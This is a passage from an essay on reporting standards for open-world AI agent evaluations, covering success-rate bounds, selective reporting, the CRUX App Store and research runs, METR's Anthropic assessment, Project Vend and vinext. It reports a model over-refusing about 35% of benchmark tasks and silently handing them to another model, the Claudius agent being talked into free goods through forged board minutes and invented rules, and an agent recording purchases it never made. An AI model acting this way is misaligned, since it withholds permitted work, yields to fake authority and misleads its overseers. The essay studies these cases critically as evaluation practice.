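In other words, an agent that succeeds 78% of the time would still fail twice in a row about one time in twenty.

If all n attempts succeed, the lower bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/n), and if all n fail, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

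| Attempts | If all succeed, the rate is at least | If all fail, the rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

Reliability is therefore expensive to demonstrate. To show a success rate of at least 90%, the App Store agent would need 29 successes in a row. At about $991 each, the runs would cost nearly $29,000 and put 29 test apps in Apple's queue.

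These bounds use only whether a run passed or failed. Evaluators usually know more than that, so the bounds are not best guesses. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra's results implied that one success at a task was followed by another about 86% of the time. A log in which the agent completes each step without trouble is also a reason to expect a second success, and a strong reject is more reason to expect a second failure than a near miss is.

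The research-paper runs don't meet the assumptions behind the 78% figure. The two runs attempted different questions, so each question had only one main attempt, and the upper bound on its success rate is 95%. If the runs were independent, 78% would still be a valid upper bound on the average of the two success rates. (If the rates are p and q, the product (1 − p)(1 − q) can't exceed the square of the average of 1 − p and 1 − q.) But both runs used the same model, scaffold and general instructions, so one shared fault could have ruined both. No formula can extend the result to AI research in general, because Kirgis and colleagues found their questions through researchers willing to work with them rather than at random.

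### Attempts that nobody reports

An agent with a 5% success rate will probably succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An evaluator could badly mislead readers by running an agent 20 times and publishing only its one success. Readers who believe that the agent succeeded on its only attempt would put the lower bound on its success rate at 5%. With the full record of one success in 20 attempts, the lower bound is about 0.26%.

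This can happen without anyone hiding anything. Twenty teams might each try a task once, and only the team whose agent succeeded might think the result worth writing up. The same selection can make agents look worse than they are. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 teams will see it fail, and that failure may be the result most people hear about.

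A report can guard against the first problem by stating the number of attempts, including abandoned ones, and when the evaluators chose which run would count. In the App Store run, both rehearsals stopped before submission, so one approval in one submission is an accurate count. The second problem is harder because it involves evaluations that are never published. A dated public notice before each run would help. Kapoor and colleagues already list some subjects for future CRUX evaluations, including AI governance, complex software engineering and physical tasks. If they also announced each run as it began, readers could see whether any went unpublished.

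### Different checks for successes and failures

One clean success can be enough to show that an agent can do a task. Many failures can still leave the question open, because the evaluator would have to rule out every reasonable scaffold, budget and set of instructions to show that the agent can't do it.

A success doesn't show that an agent can do the task if a person supplied the decisive idea or the agent found a finished solution online. Neither seems to explain the App Store result. The hint about credentials came after the agent had submitted the app, so it can't have affected Apple's decision. The agent could look up how to submit an app, but so can any developer, and following public instructions is part of the job. Looking things up would be a serious problem only if the agent had copied an existing app or followed the record of someone else's run.

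A failure may instead be due to under-elicitation, meaning the evaluators didn't get the model's best performance. The scaffold may have been poor, the budget may have been too small, or the model may have refused to do the work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a run of Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks with checkable results. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed them to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log event and not in the response, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have attributed Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. The evaluators therefore scored the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone separately from a total that included Opus 4.8's work.

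Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model in the research-paper runs because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities on frontier AI research. The restrictions may also have affected the scaffold. After the pilots, the researchers asked Fable 5 to improve it, but the changes did not help. Someone with an unrestricted model might have built a better scaffold.

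The task can also be unsuitable. The data-shift question was about prior-fitted networks, models that make predictions about a table from examples supplied with it, without retraining. It required a detector that relied on special features of these networks and would be impossible or worse with other kinds of model, so an excellent general-purpose detector would not have met the requirements. The question came from a real project, but the human researchers had months to work on it. Nobody gave a skilled researcher the same six days, so the result doesn't show whether a person would have done better in that time.

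### The warning about app-store spam

Kapoor and colleagues base a claim about society on one approved app. They tell app store operators to prepare for spam because the operators "might soon see thousands of applications submitted autonomously using agents".

The run supports part of the claim well. An agent built and submitted an app for $25, Apple approved it, and another user could reuse most of the set-up. But the figure of thousands comes from an argument about what spammers would want to do. The run did not test whether Apple would approve a hundred similar apps from one developer or notice the pattern and close the account. It also did not show how much money such apps would make.

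Evidence from the App Store is mixed. Apple's reviews seem to have slowed, but Kapoor and colleagues note that developers were still publishing far fewer apps than at the 2016 peak. Apple has therefore handled a larger volume before. Kapoor and colleagues also expect OpenClaw's security risks to limit the use of scaffolds like it, though these risks would probably deter a business with customer data more than a spammer with a disposable machine.

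Even so, the advice is reasonable, because preparing for spam can make sense even when the chance of a flood is modest, as long as preparing is much less of a burden than being caught out. But a warning that something "might soon" happen can hardly turn out to be wrong. A forecast that agents will submit, say, a tenth of new apps by the end of 2027 would be more useful, because Apple could check it. Evaluators could also ask Apple for permission to submit 20 simple apps through several new accounts, then count the approvals. That would test both reliability and Apple's defences, as long as the reviewers didn't know about the test.

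The essay's summary makes the result look slightly cleaner than it was. It describes the agent as succeeding after "making just two errors", meaning the lost credentials and the invented phone number. The agent made at least four errors, counting the nonworking sound toggle and the badly formatted screenshot, although only one required human help.

### The claim about open-ended research

The title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* covers every agent and every open-ended question in the field, but the text below it describes the findings as tentative. The claim also varies within the paper. In the introduction, Kirgis and colleagues say they have early evidence that current frontier models "cannot solve weeks-long, open-ended AI research questions". Later they say they have some evidence that agents in general-purpose scaffolds can't independently produce papers of the standard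 submitted to top conferences. The later wording is closer to what they tested.

News coverage can widen a claim further. Infobae's *Un estudio demostró que la IA no está lista para reemplazar* (2026) states in its headline that a study showed AI is not ready to replace scientists in original research. The article itself correctly describes two AI research questions, the six-day limit and the budget. But someone who read only the headline would think the study covered science in general and compared agents with people doing their jobs.

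Kirgis and colleagues write that two-thirds of the collaborators who responded to the survey said scaffold limitations might explain a failed run. That figure seems to include only those who answered "maybe", not those who answered "yes".

In reply, Kirgis and colleagues point to the later Codex run, which had many of the same faults. They also note that a similar OpenClaw set-up had published an iPhone app, and that agents in open-source scaffolds now reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago. This is good evidence that the scaffold was not simply broken, but not that it was close to the best possible. For example, nobody tried a scaffold that forced the agent to start again after several rejections.

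A commenter on the essay argued that budgeting, keeping track of a goal and deciding when work is good enough may depend more on the scaffold than on the model. If so, a better scaffold could fix some of these failures without a better model. This objection doesn't affect the essay's title, which refers to agents, but it could weaken a claim that the *models* lack judgment.

The small sample is a bigger problem. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the failures were consistent across their runs and resemble failures elsewhere. In one Epoch AI experiment, frontier models playing a complex board game could write down the lessons they learned but did not improve after 30 games. In an AI Village experiment on training a model, agents chose their data badly. These parallels make the diagnosis more credible, but we can't infer from them how often agents would succeed on other research questions. Kirgis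 and colleagues accept that agents might do better on incremental questions that need less creativity.

Critics can also object that the graders were not blind. The graders and evaluators overlapped more than the two published reviews suggest. Stephan Rabanser, a member of CRUX's core team, co-wrote the human paper on data shift and also reviewed the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues reply that both of the agents' papers were unambiguously poor and that other experts can judge the released material. As of August 2026, however, outsiders could not read their data-shift paper, which had the lower score.

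None of these objections makes it likely that the agents' papers were good. The runs are strong evidence that an agent can do the engineering and have plenty of money left, yet still fail to produce a publishable paper. They are much weaker evidence about how often agents would fail or what a better scaffold could do.

### Later evidence about AI research

The word "yet" in the essay's title means as of mid-2026. The result describes Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models came out within months. Kirgis and colleagues planned follow-up runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but had apparently published none by early December.

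Epoch AI has studied the same broad question with a separate test called InnovationEval. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also answers no and describes the evidence as early.

For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

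The two results are compatible because CRUX tested whether an agent could answer an open question by itself, while METR examined how fast a company was moving when its researchers used AI. METR found that AI was speeding up the work mainly by assisting people, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

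But METR's finding does weaken one inference that people might draw from the CRUX result. If agents can't do open-ended research, it doesn't follow that they can't greatly speed up AI progress. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses this in terms of Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes

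1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. A hundredfold speed-up on half the work doubles the overall pace. On 90% of the work, it makes the whole process about nine times faster. These figures are only illustrations, since METR measured progress in benchmark scores and not the time spent on each part of the research. But they show that a company could double its pace while people still did all the open-ended thinking, and that a lot depends on how much of the work is open-ended.

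Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended research may not be necessary for faster AI progress. The essay says that agents may speed up narrow tasks but that this won't lead to explosive progress. METR's evidence is consistent with agents speeding up narrow tasks, but it doesn't settle whether explosive progress will follow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but said it was not confident about this because its understanding had changed several times during the assessment.

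METR's estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. Infobae reports that this index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. But METR's figure could underestimate future acceleration if AI takes over more of the research.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

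Outsiders also test models later than the companies do. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Mowshowitz takes the report as a sign that within about a year AI may be able to improve itself without people, a much stronger conclusion than METR's own. The narrower lesson for CRUX is that a result for the best public model may already be out of date inside the company that made it.

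Readers can't fully check METR's assessment either. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. CRUX has released much more of its evidence, but that evidence comes from far fewer observations.

### The evaluators' own views

Evaluators choose the task, build the scaffold, decide when to help and interpret the logs, and these choices can favour one answer. Some core members of Kirgis and colleagues' team are known to be sceptical about runaway AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they tried to limit the influence of this scepticism by running pilots, giving the agents generous budgets and working with people who had different expectations.

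These safeguards are useful against a half-hearted attempt to get good results from the agents, but they do less to prevent bias in the choice of question. A team that thinks research depends on creativity may choose questions that require it and then find that agents lack it. Before the runs, seven of the twelve respondents predicted that a failure would come mainly from poor creativity and judgment. The core team later gave much the same explanation. The respondents may have understood the agents well, or the team may have seen in the logs what its members already expected. Someone who read the logs without knowing the predictions could help determine which explanation is right.

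It also helps to disclose who funded an evaluation. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences funded the CRUX study, and OpenAI donated the credits used to test its model. Scripps News reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. An evaluator who depends on a company for access may be reluctant to upset it, though such support doesn't make a result wrong.

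When collaborators disagree, the report can say so and explain how the disagreement would change the conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues report no significant reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). A footnote adds that some collaborators thought the agents' early retreat to a negative result was similar to reward hacking. The core team rejected this because it reserved the term for an agent that deceives the reviewer into giving an unsupported result a high score. Since both sides agree on what the agents did and disagree about the definition, readers of the footnote can apply their own.

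An adversarial collaboration goes further, and the essay says that CRUX would like to include adversarial collaborators in its core team. A good version for the research-paper runs might work like this:

1. A sceptic and an optimist agree on a set of unpublished papers before either sees any results.
2. The optimist builds the scaffold within a fixed budget, so nobody can blame a failure on a sceptic's poor engineering.
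3. Both choose the graders, who don't know which papers came from agents.
4. Each writes down what result would change their mind, and by how much.
5. Both read the logs separately before comparing explanations.

Two people who accept a test in advance might still disagree about what its result means for AI progress, but their dispute would be about that inference rather than the test itself.

### Overstated and supportable sentences

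A supportable sentence usually names the system, the conditions and the number of attempts. It is longer and less quotable than the overstated version.

| Overstated | Supportable |
|---|---|
| AI agents can publish iPhone apps by themselves. | Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw got one simple app through Apple's review in one attempt, with five human interventions, one of them avoidable. |
| The agent reliably handles Apple's submission process. | The agent succeeded in its only submission, which is consistent with any success rate above about 5%. It did not have to deal with a rejection. |
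| Agents will flood the App Store with spam. | An agent built and submitted an acceptable app for $25, so app stores have reason to prepare for automated spam. The run does not show how much will arrive. |
| AI agents can't do open-ended AI research. | In mid-2026, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 failed to write an acceptable paper on either of two unpublished AI research questions, with six days and $3,000 of model credit for each. |
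| The failure shows that the model lacks creativity. | The agents tended to narrow their claims instead of trying a new approach. The evaluators disagree about why, and a different scaffold might have helped. |
| AI has doubled the speed of scientific research. | METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that the company's use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration. |

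## Judging a published report, and how existing reporting standards compare

Readers of an open-world evaluation often have only a blog post by the people who ran it. An omission rarely invalidates the whole post, but it can leave a particular claim unsupported. For example, a post that omits the cost can still show that an agent did the job, but not that it did so cheaply.

### A reader's checklist

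The table pairs each question with the claim a reader should reject if the report has no answer.

| | Question | Claim that fails without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What capability was the run testing, and did the evaluators define success beforehand? | The agent passed |
| 2 | Which model version and scaffold did the agent use, and when? | Models have improved, or one model beats another |
| 3 | Which parts of the setting were real? | The agent can cope with live conditions |
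| 4 | What did the agent have to build on, such as existing tests or published solutions? | It could do the same with a new problem |
| 5 | What did people do before and during the run? | The agent worked by itself |
| 6 | What did the run use in money, tokens, time and labour? | The work was cheap or fast |
| 7 | How many attempts were there, including abandoned ones? | The agent is reliable |
| 8 | What changed along the way? | A particular change caused the improvement |
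| 9 | What does each headline number count? | Whatever the number is supposed to show |
| 10 | Who judged the result, and what did they stand to gain? | The work is good |
| 11 | Can outsiders inspect the logs and the finished work? | The evaluators' explanation of the result is right |
| 12 | What went wrong, and did anyone try to break the result? | It is safe or ready to use |

A reviewer can save time by starting with the broadest claim in the title or opening paragraph and checking the rows it depends on. The reviewer can then look for a narrower version of the claim further down, where authors often qualify it.

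### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* openly explains why Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than they had cost. The post discloses that Claudius's email tool could not send real emails and that Andon Labs was secretly posing as the wholesaler. The run therefore provides little evidence about dealing with real suppliers, although the customers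 were real.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. By then the company had switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewritten the instructions, and added software for tracking customers and stock costs. It had also added a second agent as chief executive and a third to make merchandise, and opened machines in New York and London. Because these changes overlapped, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the better models.

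The customers' behavior also changed. Anthropic mentions that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, which would have helped profits even if the agent had become no better at refusing.

The chief executive, Seymour Cash, shows how a single figure can mislead. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, which would have looked like a success if the post had reported nothing else. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price of an item. Seymour also denied over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive.

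Readers also need to know where financial figures come from. In one message that Anthropic reproduces, Seymour put revenue at $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and the remaining gap at $12,287.25, when it should have been $12,350.80. The error is small, but it is a good reason not to treat an agent's own messages as financial records.

| Question | Status | What the two posts contain |
|---|---|---|
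| Capability and success | Partly disclosed | The aim was profit, with no stated threshold for success |
| Model and scaffold | Partly disclosed | Model names, tools and a prompt excerpt |
| Real and simulated parts | Disclosed | Real customers, a hidden stand-in for the wholesaler |
| Human work | Partly disclosed | Roles and anecdotes, but no count or hours |
| Budget | Missing | No cost for model use or staff time |
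| Attempts | Partly disclosed | One continuing project with no clean break between phases |
| Changes | Partly disclosed | A list and a timeline, but the changes overlap |
| Headline number | Partly disclosed | Profit, without saying which costs it includes |
| Judge | Disclosed | The two companies that ran the test, one of which made the model |
| Logs | Missing | Selected messages only |
| Failures | Disclosed | Many, in detail |

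The missing budget matters a lot because readers can't tell whether the profit figures include the laser etching machine that Andon Labs bought before some tungsten cubes became profitable. A shop that makes $50 a week before paying for its model, shelf-stackers and equipment may be losing money overall.

The report gives too little detail about the human work to support a claim of autonomy. When the agents were about to sign a contract to sell onions at a fixed future price, an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. On another occasion, Claudius announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. People also checked every purchase. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents needed "a great deal of human support", and it would be useful to know how much.

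Anthropic's employees had already talked Claudius into discounts and free items, and outsiders won much larger concessions. Anthropic invited the Wall Street Journal to test both versions of the shop in its newsroom, as the reporter Joanna Stern describes in an account carried by To Vima. Nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One cited a made-up company rule and got the first version to cut every price to zero. That version also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, gave them all away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour, resisted for a while. Then a reporter produced forged board minutes suspending Seymour's authority, and the shop made everything free again.

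The second version therefore did much better with customers who had lost interest in tricking it than with journalists who had just begun trying. Anthropic's post on phase two mentions the newsroom test but refers readers to the newspaper for the result. A report that gives the profits from a company's own trial should also give the loss from the outside test.

Stern also learned from Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, that Claudius's model had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic's customers use, so the public model might have resisted better. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* adds that Claudius could make individual purchases of up to $80 by itself. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so a person presumably approved it and may be partly responsible for the test's most famous mistake.

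By June 2026, Andon Labs had moved on to AI-run shops and cafés. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson as doubting that humans could run the vending machine much better. The article gives no accounts and no comparison with a human shopkeeper, so readers can't check whether he is right. In a trial with about 25 Fortune journalists, a newer agent called Vendo refused to buy firearms and was not fooled by a forged letter. But it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, and then ordered everything the night before the event, with the supplies arriving just in time.

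At most, the two posts show that Claude-based agents, with better tools, newer models and regular human help, went from losing money to mostly avoiding loss-making weeks in a small shop with mostly friendly customers. They don't show that an agent can run a shop alone, or that the shop made money after all its costs.

### vinext

Next.js is a widely used framework for building websites, developed mainly by the hosting company Vercel. In February 2026, Vercel's competitor Cloudflare released vinext, which offers the same programming interface but builds sites with a different tool, Vite. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that one engineer directed Claude through more than 800 sessions, using about $1,100 in tokens. Vinext covered 94% of the interface and, in early tests, built one sample site up to four times faster than Next.js did.

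| Question | Status | What the post contains |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and success | Partly disclosed | Reimplementing a known interface, with no stated pass mark |
| Model and scaffold | Partly disclosed | "Claude" in OpenCode, with no version |
| Material to build on | Disclosed | Next.js's documentation and tests, and Vite |
| Human work | Partly disclosed | A good description, but no record of corrections |
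| Budget | Partly disclosed | Tokens, sessions and calendar time |
| Attempts | Partly disclosed | An earlier failed effort at Cloudflare, with no details |
| Headline number | Partly disclosed | 94%, without the method of counting |
| Judge | Partly disclosed | The project's own tests, many of them ported from Next.js |
| Logs and finished work | Partly disclosed | Public code, but no session logs |
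| Failures | Partly disclosed | Known gaps, but no security review |

Faulkner is unusually clear about how much he guided Claude and why the task suited AI, the two things most likely to inflate a reader's impression of the result. He writes that Claude sometimes produced code that was simply wrong, that he regularly corrected its course, and that he made the decisions about architecture and priorities. The task suited AI because Next.js has extensive documentation and thousands of tests, and Vite already handled much of the hard work. He thinks the project would have gone much less well if any one of these had been missing. Readers who take these points into account won't conclude that Claude could build an equally large framework from a vague description.

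The 94% figure is much weaker. The full claim in Cloudflare's *vinext*, an early copy of the project's own description, is that about 94% of the interface has "full or partial support". A critic on the Next.js side, posting as @feedthejim, traced the number to a 52-item checklist that Cloudflare had written itself, which is plausible because 49 out of 52 is 94%. The same critic reported that vinext passed between 10% and 20% of the 13,708 tests in Next.js's own suite, depending on the mode.

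Neither number shows how many real websites would work. A checklist can count a feature as covered when only its simplest uses work. For example, @feedthejim says that vinext had 15 tests for one routing feature, all of them on the server, while Next.js has 90 because the difficult part happens in the browser. But the Next.js suite may test a lot of behaviour that vinext deliberately leaves out, such as undocumented features. The critic also doesn't explain how the tests were run. A better measure would be the share of a random sample of existing Next.js sites that work on vinext without changes.

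The post refers to 94% of the interface, but a message that @feedthejim was answering called this "94% test coverage", which is a different and much stronger claim.

Security was the most serious omission. Within days, the security company Hacktron reported in *vinext* (2026) that an overnight scan by its AI tool had returned 45 findings. A researcher confirmed 24 of them by hand, rating four as critical and five as low or informational. In the worst case, two people using a site at the same moment could receive each other's login sessions. vinext's tests had missed this because they sent only one request at a time. Another flaw let a visitor reach a protected page by encoding one letter of its address twice.

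Vercel's chief executive, @rauchg, announced that his company had found seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical. Hacktron sells security testing and Vercel competes with Cloudflare, so both had reasons to publicise bad news about Cloudflare. But Hacktron reports that some of its findings overlapped with Vercel's and that Cloudflare fixed the problems, which is good evidence that the flaws were real.

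These flaws show that the number of passing tests was weak evidence of the code's quality. Faulkner writes that every line passes the quality gates expected of human-written code, and lists more than 2,000 tests. In the early project description, Cloudflare answers "Mostly nobody" when asked who is reviewing the code. AI agents did review changes, but an agent reviewing another agent's code could easily miss the same problems.

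The post opens by saying that customers already run vinext in production. Gergely points out in *The Pulse* that readers had to read more than 1,000 words further to learn that this meant a beta version of one government website. The warning that vinext is experimental appears at about the same point. The author disclosed the facts, but anyone who read only the first paragraph would have got the wrong impression.

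The missing model version has already caused confusion. Gergely says the model was Claude Opus 4.5, while *Cloudflare Vinext*, a post on a personal blog, says Opus 4.6. Sources also disagree about the scaffold: Faulkner credits OpenCode, and the project description credits Claude Code. Anyone using vinext to track progress between models can't tell which model produced it, a problem Cloudflare could have avoided with one line naming the version.

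Gergely also estimates that AI made the work at least 100 times faster. No human team did the same job for comparison, and the estimate depends on counting an experimental first version as equivalent to a mature framework that took years to build. AI probably saved a lot of time, but this run doesn't show how much.

Later evidence about vinext was more favorable than its critics' assessments. According to IT Writing's *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1*, the first beta came about 20 weeks after the post. By August 2026, Cloudflare's *Next.js* documentation recommended vinext as the default way to run Next.js sites on its platform, though vinext was still in beta. The original post had called vinext a drop-in replacement for Next.js, but a later project description, copied by Best of JS's *vinext*, says it is not yet one for every application. The description also says that people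 now review changes before they are merged. The $1,100 covers only the first week of what became months of work.

The original post shows at most that one engineer produced a working but insecure prototype of a large framework in a week, using a Claude model of uncertain version, $1,100 in tokens and another team's tests. That is still remarkable, since companies had tried and failed to do it by hand.

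Outsiders could correct the published account of vinext within about three days because the code was public. Anthropic reported many of the ways its employees had tricked Claudius, but outsiders could test the shop only when Anthropic invited them. If an evaluator can release only one thing, the work the AI produced is often a better choice than a longer report.

### What existing standards require

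Most existing standards are for benchmarks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, along with examples of good reporting. It is meant to be a checklist for developers and a way for outsiders to assess existing reports.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) is an example of the second use. It compares three reports that AI developers published in spring 2025 with STREAM, which did not exist at the time. Such a comparison can show which information developers leave out when nobody asks for it, but not that a developer broke a rule. Doing the same with the ten open-world evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed would give stronger evidence for their claim about missing information.

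STREAM's current version is for benchmarks in one area of risk, so it is a poor fit for a week-long run in which a person restarts the software and answers the agent's questions. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (2025) is also for benchmarks, and has their builders check whether only an agent with the right skill could pass a task and whether the grader can recognise success. Both checks are useful for a single run, but neither covers who helped the agent.

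Doctors have long reported single cases, and the CARE guidelines, which date from 2013, give them a checklist for doing so. A report on one patient has to include a timeline, the treatments, any changes to them with reasons, unexpected events, and the limits of what the case can show. It is not expected to give a success rate. The table compares these requirements with the recommendations for open-world evaluations and with the practice of a large benchmark project, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026).

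| Topic | Recommendations of Kapoor and colleagues | CARE guidelines | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | When, why and how people stepped in | Treatments, changes and the reasons for them | Little to record, because the runs are automated |
| Budgets | Cost alongside capability | No close equivalent | Automatic tracking of tokens and dollars |
| Repeat runs | Success rates over many attempts, where feasible | None expected | 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks |
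| Scope of claims | What a success would support | Strengths and limitations of the case | Results for named models, scaffolds and benchmarks |

CARE covers unexpected events and the patient's own perspective, which the AI recommendations mostly lack. For an agent, unexpected events would include an invented phone number or an unsolicited email. The nearest equivalent to the patient's perspective in an open-world evaluation is a statement from people who dealt with the agent, such as customers or a platform's reviewers. Stern's account of stocking the machine by hand and watching the newsroom bankrupt it is a good example.

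A doctor seldom has a commercial interest in making a case look remarkable, whereas Anthropic was testing its own model and Cloudflare was launching a product. A standard for reporting single AI cases therefore needs a stronger rule on conflicts of interest than CARE has. It also needs to require that reports state the budget, because an agent's result can depend heavily on how much the evaluator spends.

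### Enforcement and the burden on small teams

Journals and conferences can enforce a reporting standard by asking for a completed checklist with each submission. This would not cover company blog posts, which is how Project Vend and vinext were both published. A rule for papers alone would miss many of the best-known claims and apply to the academics who already report the most detail.

Other organisations have some leverage over the rest:

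- **Funders** can make the checklist a condition of a grant and pay for the hours it takes.
- **Laboratories** can apply it to their own posts, and can give outside evaluators early access to models.
- **Government institutes** can use it in their own reports and ask for it when a company offers an evaluation as evidence.
- **Leaderboards and news outlets** can decline to repeat a number whose meaning the authors don't explain.

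Chen and colleagues ask funders, coalitions and conference organisers to agree on best practices, and suggest that those who run leaderboards build good reporting into them. They also want AI developers to examine the evaluation community's practices. None of this is compulsory. Government institutes could probably do the most in the short term, because they run long evaluations themselves and companies want their cooperation.

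The main objection to a demanding reporting standard is that it would deter small teams. Long evaluations are already expensive, and Chen and colleagues expect that independent evaluators will increasingly need more funding to take part. Evaluators may also fear retaliation from the companies whose models they test. If the standard adds weeks of paperwork, a university group may give up while a company continues to publish what it chooses. Readers would then have less independent evidence, even if the reports were tidier.

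This is a serious problem for the items that take the most resources, such as log reading, expert grading and repeat runs. Most of the checklist takes far less work. The evaluators already know which model they used, how many times they tried, which parts were simulated and what their headline number measures. Cloudflare could have fixed most of the gaps in its post by adding a paragraph. The companies in these two cases are also large, so a lack of resources doesn't explain the omissions.

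Software can also do some of the work if the team sets it up before the run. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues report that adding one benchmark used to take up to a week of one person's time, and that their shared software cut weeks of set-up to hours. It automatically records costs and every call to the model. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each, and they released all the logs. The free Transect tool from Pilditch and colleagues can help with long runs, but someone still has to define the labels, pay for the model that applies them and check the results.

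Small teams also need protection from the companies they study. Kapoor and colleagues call for legal safe harbours, which are promises not to punish evaluators whose safety tests would otherwise break a model's terms of service. The risk of losing access over an unflattering log discourages a team from publishing much more than the time it takes to fill in a form.

A reasonable compromise is to make the requirements depend on the claim. Every report would answer the twelve questions briefly, with "not recorded" allowed as an answer. A team that claims only that an agent did something once would just have to add the finished work. A team that claims the agent is reliable would also have to publish its repeat runs, and a team that claims the agent worked alone would also have to publish the full record of human help. A small group that couldn't do this extra work could still meet the standard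 by claiming less.
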